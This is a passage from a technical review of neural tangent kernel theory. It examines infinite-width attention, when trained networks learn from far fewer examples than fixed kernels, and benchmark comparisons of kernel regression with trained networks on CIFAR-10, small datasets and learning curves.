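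The guarantee doesn't apply in these cases, but the kernel may still change little in training, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Wenger and colleagues also moved the weights in random directions instead of following a training run. The small problem is a harder test than it looks, because scaling the inputs to length 1 puts all 16 points on a quarter of a circle. The closest two are therefore probably less than 1° apart, which keeps λ_min below 0.003. This both enlarges the region to check and tightens the limit on the change.

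Two other tests measured performance. One used a contextual bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and learns only that action's reward. A common rule is to add γ times the uncertainty to each action's predicted reward and pick the action with the highest total. NTK theory provides a value of γ with a near-optimal guarantee, but even for a three-layer network this value quickly became so large that the algorithm did almost nothing but explore. It often did no better than choosing at random, and increasing the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. A constant γ of 0.01 worked best, although nobody could have known that value in advance.

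The remaining test concerned forgetting, because a network in the kernel regime should lose less of what it learned on old tasks when it trains on new ones. Wenger and colleagues confirmed this for two-layer networks on rotated MNIST digits, where the weights also moved less as the width increased. Wide residual networks trained to high accuracy on sequences of image tasks forgot no less as they became wider, and their weights still moved a long way. When training on each task was short, the wider networks appeared to forget less, but mostly because they had learned less in the first place.

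The width required for the theory to work depends on the prediction, the network's depth, the amount of data and how long training runs. Lee and colleagues' linearisation was already accurate at a width of 2,048.

### Attention at infinite width

Large transformers are shallow relative to their width. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers of width 12,288, so its L/m is about 0.008. But Hanin and Nica's formula does not cover residual connections or attention, so this small ratio does not establish that a transformer's departures from the kernel limit are small.

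An attention layer lets each token (a word or part of a word) collect information from other tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The inner product of one token's query with another's key is a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A layer contains several of these units, called heads, in parallel, and an output matrix combines their results.

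At initialisation, an attention score is a sum of random terms, one for each entry of the query. The sum is usually divided by the square root of the number of terms, so the score stays random and of order 1 however wide the head is. Every coordinate of the head's output uses the same random attention weights, so widening the head doesn't average the randomness away. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi proved in 2025 that the infinite-width limit of a single softmax attention layer is not Gaussian.

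*Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) solves this by letting the number of heads go to infinity as well. The layer's contribution to the NTK splits into parts for the output, value, query and key matrices. The last three are sums over heads, and averaging over many independent heads makes them deterministic. With H heads, we should expect a remaining random error of order 1/√H, or about 10% for the 96 heads in each of GPT-3's layers.

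Another option is to divide each score by the full number of terms in the inner product. Yang's general theorems for transformers use this scaling. In the limit, the scores then settle to fixed values, which are zero if the query and key weights are independent. In that case, every token attends equally to every other at initialisation, so attention starts as a plain average.

### Does linearised attention stay outside the kernel regime?

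Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, make a stronger claim about a simplified model. They replace the exponential in softmax by its linear approximation and remove the query, key and value matrices. If X is the matrix whose rows are the training images, each scaled to length 1, their attention step is

X → XXᵀX.

This replaces each image with a sum of all the training images, each weighted by its inner product with the original image. The resulting vectors are rescaled to length 1 and fed into a two-layer ReLU network in which only the hidden weights are trained.

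The step cubes the Gram matrix of the raw images, G = XXᵀ, because XXᵀX times its own transpose is G³. This cubes every eigenvalue, and therefore also the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest positive one. For two images with a similarity of 0.9, κ rises from 19 to 6,859. Minoza and colleagues derive a required width of order κ⁶ n log n. They measured κ at about 1,200 on MNIST and 8,700 on CIFAR-10, which gives widths above 10²⁴ and 10²⁹.

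The proof doesn't support the word "cannot". It bounds the random error in the initial kernel and finds a width that makes this bound small, which shows that such a width is enough, not that a smaller one would fail. A similar argument in the paper gives a width of κ² n log n for the plain ReLU network, or about 10¹² units on MNIST, yet the paper uses the plain network as its example of one that converges. The attention step also has no trainable weights, so the model is an ordinary two-layer network with transformed inputs, and its kernel approaches a fixed limit as m grows. Cubing the eigenvalues mainly makes some directions extremely slow to learn.

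The experiments measure the distance between the outputs of the trained network and the predictions of kernel regression with the infinite-width kernel.

| Dataset | Network | Distance, m = 16 | m = 1,024 | m = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain ReLU | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| MNIST | With linearised attention | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain ReLU | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | With linearised attention | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

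As width grows, the distance between the network and its kernel prediction falls for the plain network and rises for the attention network. But on CIFAR-10, the attention network is closer to its kernel prediction than the plain network is at all three widths. On MNIST, the plain network's distance falls by only 13% while its width grows 256-fold.

The training method makes these numbers hard to interpret. Minoza and colleagues trained with Adam and used cross-entropy loss for the ten-class tasks, while kernel regression corresponds to gradient descent on the squared loss. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.01 and the learning rate was 0.001. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so ten steps in the same direction move it about as far as its typical initial size. That could take a network out of the kernel regime whether or not it has attention.

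The same paper also compares the finite- and infinite-width Gram matrices directly, using one minus their cosine similarity. By this measure, the attention network does approach its limit as the width grows. Minoza and colleagues reconcile the two results by saying that cosine similarity ignores the size of the eigenvalues. This is only partly right, because cosine similarity ignores a factor common to all the eigenvalues and is insensitive to the smallest ones, but it would detect a large change in the relative sizes of the largest ones.

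The result matters in practice because some methods for tracing a prediction back to training examples assume a nearly fixed kernel. Minoza and colleagues made small adversarial changes to the most influential tenth of the MNIST training images. The estimated influence changed sign for 28.9% of these images with linearised attention and 3.3% without it. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the rates were similar, at 14.0% with linearised attention and 15.5% without it. These estimates use the finite network's own kernel, so they show that it is sensitive to the training images, whether or not it is close to its infinite-width limit.

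These results don't carry over directly to full transformers, which attend to the tokens within one input rather than to the whole training set, and which train their query, key and value matrices. Minoza and colleagues extend their bound to include these matrices, but the attention is still linear and still runs over the training set. When they restored softmax without the trained matrices, the attention weights became almost uniform, and every image turned into nearly the same average image. The finite and infinite-width kernels then agreed at every width, but only because the images had become nearly indistinguishable.

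## Which functions do networks learn from far fewer examples than a fixed kernel?

According to the learning-curve formula, the NTK of a fully connected network needs about 170,000 examples to learn the cubic part of a target on a 100-dimensional sphere, even if the target depends on only one direction in the input space. A network that changes its features can learn many such targets from far fewer examples, as long as it can find that direction from a simpler part of the target.

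### Why a rotation-invariant kernel needs so many examples

A kernel is rotation-invariant if rotating both inputs together leaves its value unchanged. The limiting NTK of a fully connected network has this property at any depth, because Gaussian initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) worked out what such kernels can learn from inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions.

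A fixed kernel needs many examples to learn the target (u · x)³ − 3(u · x), where u is a fixed unit vector and d = 100. Subtracting 3(u · x) removes nearly all of the linear part and leaves an almost pure cubic. The pure cubics on the input sphere form a space of 171,600 dimensions. A kernel predictor is a weighted sum of the n functions k(x, xᵢ), whose cubic parts span at most n of those dimensions. Because the kernel and the input distribution treat all directions alike, this span contains, on average over training sets, at most a fraction n/171,600 of the cubic's variance. With 10,000 examples the kernel therefore misses at least 94% of the variance, even with the best possible weights, and learning half of it takes at least 85,800 examples. A cubic that involves all 100 directions is no harder to learn, so the kernel gains nothing from this target depending on only one.

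Ghorbani and colleagues proved the general version for large d. If n is well below d^k, no predictor built from a rotation-invariant kernel can beat the best polynomial of degree k − 1. Kernel ridge regression reaches this limit once n is well above d^(k−1), even with a ridge penalty close to zero. This holds for each fixed target, whereas many classical lower bounds cover only the worst target in a large class. *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (2021) proves a similar barrier for a wide range of kernels and input distributions.

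Even with unlimited data, a linearised two-layer network also needs on the order of d^k weights to fit a degree-k polynomial. An ordinary network can approximate a smooth function that depends on only one direction of the input with a number of units that doesn't grow with d, but only if training finds the right weights.

Ghorbani and colleagues point to one case where a network provably needs far fewer examples than a fixed kernel. If the target is a single neuron, σ(u · x), gradient descent on a single neuron learns it from on the order of d log d examples, where d is the input dimension, or about 460 for d = 100. The error of any rotation-invariant kernel stays above a positive constant for any number of examples polynomial in d, unless σ is a polynomial. The comparison favours the network, however, because the network has the same form as the target and only has to find the direction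 u.

### How one gradient step finds the relevant directions

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, removed much of this advantage. Their target is a polynomial of degree p in r unknown directions, with r much smaller than d. Such a target is a multi-index model, or a single-index model if r = 1. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, which in high dimensions behave much like points on the sphere. The network is a two-layer ReLU network with zero initial output, and training has three stages:

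1. Fit a linear function to the labels and subtract it.
2. Take one large gradient step on the hidden weights, with weight decay that exactly cancels their initial values, so that only the gradient remains.
3. Draw new random biases, freeze the hidden layer and train the output weights with a ridge penalty.

The gradient step does the feature learning. For hidden unit j, the gradient is proportional to the average of label times input over the examples that activate the unit. With unlimited data this average is

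Hwⱼ/√(2π), plus smaller terms,

where wⱼ is the unit's initial weight vector and H is the target's matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, averaged over inputs. The target changes only along the r relevant directions, so Hwⱼ always lies in the space they span. For the target ((u · x)² − 1)/2, for example, H = uuᵀ, and the step turns every unit's weights into a multiple of u.

This takes about d² examples, because the random error in the average must be smaller than the signal, Hwⱼ. A random unit vector wⱼ has an overlap of about 1/√d with any fixed direction, so Hwⱼ has a length of about 1/√d. Each example contributes a vector of length about √d to the average, so n examples leave a random error of length about √(d/n), which is smaller than 1/√d once n exceeds d².

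After the step, all hidden units respond to the same r directions. Training the output weights is then kernel regression in r dimensions instead of d, which takes on the order of r^p examples. In total, the theorem requires n of order

d²r + dr^p.

The factor d in the second term appears because both training stages use the same examples, and it disappears if the output layer is trained on new ones. Most of the training still uses a fixed kernel, and the network's advantage comes from the single step that adapts this kernel to the target.

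The table sets all constants to 1 and takes d = 100. For the kernel, it gives the number of independent polynomials of the highest degree.

| Target | Rotation-invariant kernel | Network, by the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic plus cubic, 1 direction | 171,600 | 10,100 |
| Quadratic plus quartic, 1 direction | 4.4 million | 10,100 |
| Degree 4, 3 directions | 4.4 million | 38,100 |

Damian and colleagues tested their method on a target made of a quadratic plus a quartic in one direction, with d = 10 and noisy labels. Its error fell almost to the noise level, even with 100 hidden units. Random features and the linearised network learned only the quadratic part, which left half of the target's variance unexplained.

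The learned directions also help with other tasks. Once the network has found them, it can learn a new polynomial in the same directions from only about r^p further examples, however large d is. Pretraining would give no such benefit with a fixed kernel.

This training procedure is simpler than ordinary training. Damian and colleagues leave training both layers together to future work, because the layers then depend on each other in ways that are difficult to control. Their count of d² examples is probably not the lowest possible. They note that an algorithm by Chen and Meka learns such polynomials from a number of examples proportional to d when r and p are fixed, although it isn't a form of gradient descent.

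### When the first step finds nothing

The theorem requires H to have rank r, so that the gradients cover every relevant direction. The pure cubic (u · x)³ − 3(u · x) does not meet this condition, because its second derivative along u is 6(u · x), which averages to zero, so H = 0. The next term in the gradient has length about 1/d and exceeds the random error only when n is above d³. For this target, a single step therefore needs about as many examples as the kernel.

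More steps might help, but Damian and colleagues argue that gradient descent needs at least on the order of d^(p/2) examples to learn a pure polynomial of degree p in one unknown direction. For the cubic with d = 100, this lower bound is 1,000, far below the kernel's 171,600. They call the argument heuristic because the underlying theorem allows the errors in each gradient to be adversarial, while sampling errors are random. The theorem also covers only methods that use the labels through averages of the label times a function of the input. Training that reuses examples doesn't fit this description exactly, because after one step the weights depend on the labels, so the next gradient can contain the squares of the labels.

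Damian and colleagues used this pure cubic as the new task in their transfer experiment, also with d = 10. A network pretrained on the target with a quadratic part began to learn the cubic from a handful of examples, because it had already learned the direction from the quadratic part.

When the target has a linear part, a network can find the relevant direction from even fewer examples. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, studied the first gradient step when the number of examples n, the input dimension d and the width grow in proportion. With so few examples, rotation-invariant kernels can learn only linear functions. The first step moves every hidden unit's weights along nearly the same vector, the average of label times input, by an amount proportional to the unit's output weight. This vector estimates the linear part of the target,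 which has length of order 1. The random error in the estimate is about √(d/n), which is small enough when n is a moderate multiple of d.

Whether this helps depends on the size of the step. Ba and colleagues trained the output layer on fresh data after the step and compared two learning rates for single-index targets:

- With a learning rate of order 1, the new features always improve on the random ones if the target and the activation both have a linear part. But they can't beat the best linear model, even after any fixed number of such steps.
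- With a learning rate of order √m, where m is the width, the trained features beat the best linear model for certain targets, and therefore also beat the NTK.

The small step changes each unit's weights by much less than their initial size, so each unit still behaves like a linear function plus noise. The large step, which has the same scaling as the maximal update parameterisation, changes each unit's input by order 1. The unit's nonlinearity then acts on the relevant direction, and the output layer can use the result to fit a curved function.

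### Parities and staircases

Similar differences appear when the inputs are strings of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the target depends on a few unknown bits. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two targets:

z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃,

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the relevant bits. The product z₁z₂z₃ is a parity, because its sign depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd.

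Any kernel needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either target for every possible choice of the three bits. For d = 100 there are 161,700 triples, and their products are all uncorrelated. The n functions in a kernel predictor can therefore capture, on average over the triples, at most a fraction n/161,700 of a product's variance. This argument also applies to kernels that aren't rotation invariant. A kernel designed for one triple could learn its product easily, but no kernel can do this for most of them.

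Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network learns the second target from on the order of d examples, but not the first. Their network uses the mean-field scaling, and SGD sees each example only once. As d grows, the initial weights on the relevant bits become negligible, so we can treat them as zero. Early in training, the gradient for the weight on bit zᵢ is then proportional to the average of

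target × σ′(w · z) × zᵢ,

where w contains the hidden unit's weights on the relevant bits and z the bits themselves. While w is zero, σ′ is a constant. For the second target, only i = 1 gives a non-zero average, from the term z₁ × z₁ = 1, so the weight on z₁ grows. Now σ′ varies with z₁, and for i = 2 the average includes z₁z₂ × z₁ × z₂ = 1. The weight on z₂ starts to grow, and then the weight on z₃ in the same way. For the target z₁z₂z₃, all three averages are zero at the start, so none of the weights moves.

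The general condition is that we can list the target's products in an order where each adds at most one new bit. The target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ fails because its second product adds two. This merged-staircase property is necessary for learning from order d examples in this setting, and sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients. Some targets with too much symmetry are exceptions. For z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄, the weights on z₁ and z₂ stay equal, as do those on z₃ and z₄, so the network can't distinguish z₁z₃ from z₂z₃. In a simulation with 100 bits and 100 hidden units, the network learned the four products of a longer staircase one after another, from lowest degree to highest.

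The condition applies to this particular type of training. Damian and colleagues point out that the product of two bits (the XOR function) violates it, yet two-layer networks can learn a noisy version of XOR from a number of examples proportional to d. They attribute the difference to the initial weights, which in a real network are small but not zero.

Parities of many bits are hard to learn for any method that relies on averages of the label times a function of the input. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 bits out of 100, and the products of different choices are uncorrelated. For any one function of the input, normalised to variance 1, the squared correlation with the label is therefore below 10⁻¹³ on average over these choices, so the gradient contains almost no information about which bits matter. However, if the labels have no noise, little more than 100 examples are enough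 to identify the bits by solving linear equations modulo 2.

According to Abbe and colleagues, Daniely and Malach showed in 2020 that gradient descent can learn parities, given unlimited data, if the input distribution is made uneven so that it correlates with the label. Damian and colleagues explain that the uneven distribution skews the gradient towards the relevant bits. The result shows a gap between what networks and fixed features can learn, but it doesn't show that networks can learn parities of many evenly distributed bits.

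The analyses of Damian, Ba, Abbe and their colleagues cover only two-layer networks. For deeper networks, Abbe and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which networks with quadratic activations learn a complicated target hierarchically. Huang and Deng report in their review that theoretical work has since shifted from lazy training to feature learning, and they regard the effects of finite width and finite data as the main frontier.

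### When the kernel does nearly as well

In these lower bounds, the inputs vary equally in all directions or bits, so they give no hint of which ones matter. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, studied inputs that do give a hint. The target depends on d₀ of the d directions, and the inputs have variance v in each of these and variance 1 in the others. They proved that a rotation-invariant kernel then behaves as if the input dimension were

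d_eff = max(d₀, d/v).

The kernel needs on the order of d_eff^k examples to learn a degree-k polynomial, because its eigenvalue for such a polynomial depends on the share of the total variance in each relevant direction, which is roughly 1/d_eff. The table shows the effect on a cubic for d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, the dimensions used in the simulations.

| Variance v in the relevant directions | Effective dimension | Examples for a cubic, without constants |
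|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1.1 billion |
| 8 | 128 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 16 | 4,096 |

At v = 64, the kernel does as well as one built with the 16 relevant directions known in advance. In the simulations, trained networks had much lower test error than the NTK, but the gap narrowed as v increased.

Images may be closer to the favourable case, because both their variance and their labels depend mostly on low spatial frequencies, the broad patterns of light and dark. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. On the original images, a two-layer network, its linearisation and the corresponding kernels had similar accuracy. As they added high-frequency noise to the training and test images, all the methods lost accuracy, but the kernels and the linearised network lost it much faster than the trained network. The theory predicts this result, because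 the noise spreads the variance over more directions.

Low-dimensional data can also help trained networks. Kharel and colleagues show that if the inputs lie on an m-dimensional surface, the effective dimension in their generalisation bound can depend on m instead of d. This requires the trained network's gradients to vary smoothly within a limited number of regions. They measure the number of regions in experiments but don't prove that training keeps it small.

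Building knowledge of the task into a kernel can also help. The NTK of a convolutional network treats neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones, so it isn't rotation-invariant and the lower bounds for rotation-invariant kernels don't apply to it. An image of 1,024 pixels has about 178 million products of three different pixels. A kernel that combines pixels only within 3 × 3 patches has 84 such products per patch, or at most about 86,000 in total. If it also averages over positions, only 84 remain. These restrictions reduce the number of examples needed without any feature learning, but only if the labels depend on products of nearby pixels.

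Ghorbani and colleagues compared a small convolutional network with its NTK on CIFAR-10 and found comparable accuracy on the original images. They then replaced more and more of the images' low frequencies with noise, which left both methods to rely on the weaker high-frequency signal. The kernel's accuracy fell much faster than the network's.

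## How do fixed kernels compare with trained networks on real data?

Convolutional networks larger than the one Ghorbani and colleagues tested generally do better than the kernels corresponding to those networks, even on ordinary images. In the clearest experiments, the difference grows with the amount of data. Fixed kernels do well on small datasets and in comparisons with plainly trained fully connected networks.

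### The exact convolutional kernel

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so its kernel has to compare two images position by position. Arora and colleagues showed how to compute this kernel, the convolutional NTK, exactly for ReLU networks. The calculation starts with the products of pixel values at pairs of positions, one in each image. At every layer it sums these over 3 × 3 patches and applies the same Gaussian averages as the recursion for fully connected networks. The final step depends on whether the network flattens the last hidden layer, giving each position its own output weights, or first averages over all positions (global average pooling).

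The comparison networks had 1,024 channels per layer and were trained on CIFAR-10 with the squared loss. Their training left out batch normalisation, weight decay and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), because the kernel had no counterpart to them. The table shows test accuracy.

| Layers | Flattened: network | Flattened: kernel | Pooled: network | Pooled: kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
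| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel reached 77.43% accuracy, about 10 points above the previous record for a fixed kernel and 5.5 points below the corresponding trained network. At three layers, the kernels were more accurate than the networks, although the three-layer network without pooling never fully fitted its training data. Going from 3 to 21 layers raised the accuracy of the network without pooling by nearly 16 points but did not improve its kernel's. Depth therefore helps this network in a way that its fixed kernel doesn't capture.

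Arora and colleagues also tested kernels computed from the gradients of random networks with 128 channels, using only the first two CIFAR-10 classes. These approximate kernels were up to 5 percentage points less accurate than the exact one. A poor result for a linearised network of ordinary width can therefore understate the accuracy of the infinite-width kernel.

### What a large Gram matrix costs

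With pooling, computing each entry of the Gram matrix means comparing all 1,024 positions in one CIFAR-10 image with all 1,024 in the other, about a million pairs per layer. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) puts the computing time for a pooled kernel on all of CIFAR-10 at about 1,200 GPU-hours. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives about 300 GPU-hours for the kernel of a convolutional design called Myrtle, and less than one GPU-minute for a Gaussian kernel.

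The number of entries grows as n², and solving the equations directly takes on the order of n³ operations. The table shows the storage for only half of the matrix because the other half is its mirror image.

| Training images n | Entries | Storage in double precision | n³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2.5 billion | 10 GB | 10¹⁴ |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 4 TB | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 million | 25 trillion | 100 TB | 10²⁰ |

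Adlam and colleagues scaled to five million images by dividing the matrix into blocks, computing the blocks on many GPUs and storing them on disk. They then solved Kα = y with the conjugate gradient method, which improves an approximate solution step by step. Each step multiplies K by one vector, which takes on the order of n² operations. Approximations that replace K with a simpler matrix need less computation, but they gave clearly lower accuracy on 1.6 million images.

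Rounding errors also limit these kernels. Their eigenvalues span several orders of magnitude, and the smallest can be smaller than the rounding errors of single-precision arithmetic. Lee and colleagues found that this happens at about 10,000 images for pooled kernels, so they used double precision.

Prediction also takes a lot of compute, because each new image has to be compared with every training image. At the rate of 1,200 GPU-hours for the full dataset, each prediction takes a minute or two of GPU time, whereas a trained network needs a single pass. The compute needed for a pooled kernel grows with the square of the number of pixels, so going from CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixels to the 224 × 224 common for ImageNet multiplies it by 7⁴, or 2,401.

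### Better kernels

Augmentation is a standard part of network training but is difficult to use with kernels, since every altered copy of an image adds a row to the Gram matrix. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, found a way to put some of it into the kernel itself. For a group of image shifts g, they define

K_G(x, x′) = the average of K(gx, x′) over all shifts g.

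If shifting both images together leaves K unchanged, regression with K_G on the original images gives exactly the same predictions as regression with K on all the shifted copies. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 shifts, so regression on all the copies would need a kernel matrix with about a million times as many entries.

Global average pooling is this kind of averaging, over every possible shift with wrap-around at the edges. Large shifts produce unrealistic images, such as one with the top of an animal at the bottom of the picture, so Li and colleagues averaged only over shifts of a few pixels. Their kernel reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they also used horizontal flips and a preprocessing step that compares each image with random patches from the training set. This is about the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. However, their kernel describes a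 network in which only the last layer learns, so it is the Gaussian-process kernel and not the NTK.

Lee and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, using three architectures on CIFAR-10. They started with plain training (a small learning rate and no regularisation), then added common techniques one at a time. The full recipe in the table combines augmentation, weight decay, a large learning rate and early stopping. The improved NTK uses augmentation and whitening, which makes the variance of the inputs more equal across directions.

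| Architecture | Network, plain | NTK, plain | Network, full recipe | NTK, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 58.3% | 69.4% | 61.5% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 60.7% | 66.8% | 85.6% | 70.5% |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80.6% | 77.0% | 86.7% | 83.7% |

With plain training, the kernel beats the network in two of the three cases. It beats the fully connected network mainly because the network's random initial function remains in its predictions. When Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of 64 such networks, accuracy rose to about 58%, the same as the kernel's. Averaging networks with pooling raised their accuracy to about 85%, above the best kernel for that architecture, so random variation does not explain the gap between network and kernel in that case.

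Partial whitening raised the pooled kernel's accuracy from 77% to 83%, but complete whitening lowered it. This fits Ghorbani and colleagues' result that uneven variance can help a kernel, because complete whitening removes the unevenness.

The Gaussian-process kernel usually did slightly better than the NTK, scoring 84.8% against 83.7% in the improved pooled version. In the fixed-kernel limit, training the hidden layers therefore brought no benefit on these images over training only the last layer. This is surprising because people expect most of the useful learning in ordinary networks to happen in the hidden layers.

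A convolutional layer uses the same filter at every position, so shifting an image shifts its hidden activations. In an infinitely wide flattened network, however, sharing filters makes no difference to the output. When Lee and colleagues shifted the test images, a wide flattened network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one. A narrower network trained with weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly, so the benefit of shared filters seems to depend on leaving the kernel regime.

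Lee and colleagues also attribute the poor performance of linearised pooled networks to slow optimisation. Pooling multiplies the ratio of the kernel's largest to smallest eigenvalue by roughly the number of pixels, which makes gradient descent about 1,000 times slower. After more than 10 million training steps, the best linearised pooled network still had a training accuracy below 90% and a test accuracy of about 70%. The infinite-width kernel, which they solved directly instead of by gradient descent, reached a test accuracy of 77%. This supports Chizat and colleagues' view that their own linearised networks did badly partly because of slow optimisation.

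Using 20 original or altered versions of each image, Adlam and colleagues reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a kernel, which they believed was the highest for a pure kernel method. An ordinary Myrtle network trained with augmentation reaches 96.0%. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set of similar images, the kernel scored 79.4% and the network 89.8%, which widened the gap from 4.8 to 10.4 percentage points.

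A good fixed kernel can match some trained networks on natural images. A Myrtle kernel trained on 1.6 million images from CIFAR-5m scored 89.5% on held-out images from the same dataset, compared with 89.4% for a ResNet-18 in earlier work. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a kernel reached 44.7% without augmentation, between two published networks at 43.1% and 45.4%. These comparisons don't pair each network with its own kernel, so they can't isolate the effect of the kernel changing during training.

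### Small datasets

Kernels have done best on small datasets. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) tested the NTK on the UCI repository, a collection of mostly small, labelled tables of measurements. An NTK classifier beat both the corresponding finite networks and random forests, the previous best method on this benchmark. A convolutional NTK also beat ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network, by 1 to 3 percentage points when both were trained on 10 to 640 CIFAR-10 images.

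The NTK also did well in two later comparisons. In *Random Features for the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021), it had the best results of the methods tested on 90 UCI datasets with 10 to 5,000 examples, ahead of AdaBoost, random forests and nearest neighbours. *Weighted Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021) found that the NTK was much more accurate than five-layer networks of width 1,024 on ten UCI datasets. A variant that weights parts of the kernel differently improved accuracy by another 2 to 3 points.

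One likely reason is that the kernel's prediction doesn't include a random initial function. *Harnessing the Power* suggests this explanation, and Lee and colleagues' results with averaged networks support it. Small datasets also give a network less information to learn features from, and they avoid the computational demands of a large Gram matrix.

The same method works on some scientific data. Adlam and colleagues predicted how mutations affect a protein from a virus used in gene therapy, using between 82,000 and 284,000 examples. Their kernel beat the best published result on three of six ways of splitting the data and fell short on the other three. When predicting the biological activity of molecules, it scored 0.265 on a precision measure, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for comparable simple graph networks and a record of 0.301.

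Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Reboot*, compared NTK regression with a network trained to map each pixel's coordinates to its colour, using a single image as the whole dataset. They then hid a circular region in a picture of flowers. Inside the hole, the kernel's colours were closer to the original by the usual error measure (12.1 decibels against the network's 9.0, where higher is better), but the kernel produced a blur while the network filled the hole with flower-like detail. The kernel favours smooth functions, which helps it achieve a low squared error but not a convincing picture. This result comes from one image, and the network trained for only 1,000 steps.

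### Does more data widen the gap?

A comparison at one dataset size can mislead, because the method with lower error at that size may have higher error at another. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) therefore measured how quickly error falls as the training set grows, using the dog and horse images from the synthetic dataset CIFAR-5m.

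They compared three models: a Myrtle network with 64 channels in its first layer, the empirical NTK of that network at initialisation, and the limiting NTK. They used the NTK parameterisation, so that all three would become the same model at infinite width. They also trained all three in the same way, with the squared loss, SGD with momentum, a learning rate of 4.0 and batches of 200 images, and recorded each model's error at its best stopping time. To each learning curve they fitted the formula

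error = A (1/n + α)^β,

where A, α and β are constants. While α is negligible, the error falls as n^(−β).

| Model | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Limiting NTK | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

The last column follows from the exponents and holds only before the curve starts to level off at A α^β. The network's measured error fell from 15.0% with 500 images to 4.1% with 64,000, an average exponent of about 0.27, which is still well above the kernel's fitted value.

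In the theory of power-law learning curves, a fixed kernel has one exponent for a given task, so a network with a larger exponent has an advantage that keeps growing with the dataset size n. With few images, the network did no better than the limiting NTK on this task, and it moved ahead only as the dataset grew, which also explains why the small-data comparisons favoured kernels.

Vyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different task, deciding whether a house number from SVHN is odd or even. The exponents were 0.19 for the initial empirical NTK, 0.22 for the limiting NTK and 0.28 for the network. They also checked whether one training choice caused the gap on CIFAR-5m.

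| Change to the network's training | Network's exponent | Limiting NTK's exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Width 16 | 0.276 | 0.213 |
| Width 1,024 | 0.279 | 0.213 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 | 0.213 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 | 0.213 |
| Full training set at every step | 0.294 | 0.213 |
| No momentum | 0.310 | 0.213 |
| No early stopping | 0.292 | 0.219 |
| Learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 | 0.213 |

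The advantage remained after every change except the last. The kernels also used more precise arithmetic than the networks, and the networks didn't start from an output of exactly zero, but removing either difference hardly changed the network's error. Replacing the linearisation with a second-order approximation wasn't enough to reach the network's exponent.

### Width and learning rate

At infinite width, the network and the limiting NTK must have the same error. So if a finite network has lower error than the limiting NTK, widening it enough must raise its error. Vyas and colleagues looked for this effect with 4,000 CIFAR-5m images and widths from 16 to 1,024. The error of the empirical NTK at initialisation fell steadily with width, towards that of the limiting NTK. The network's error also fell at first, but then started to rise towards the kernel's. The rise was clearer on SVHN, where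 using a training set of 1,000 images allowed them to test widths up to 4,096.

Lee and colleagues had seen something similar on CIFAR-10. With the NTK parameterisation, their flattened convolutional network performed best at an intermediate width. Their other networks, including the pooled one, kept improving with width, so the decline doesn't appear in every setting at the widths researchers can test. The advice that wider is better also comes mostly from networks with other parameterisations. Under µP, for example, widening a network doesn't move it towards a fixed kernel.

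The last row of the table shows the most important limitation. With a learning rate 1,000 times lower, closer to the gradient flow that most NTK theory assumes, the network's exponent fell slightly below the limiting NTK's but stayed above the 0.185 of the network's own initial kernel. Part of the apparent effect of finite width therefore comes from large steps. Vyas and colleagues chose a main learning rate low enough for the kernels to converge, so the network's advantage at that rate, unlike the catapult effect, doesn't depend on starting above the stability threshold.

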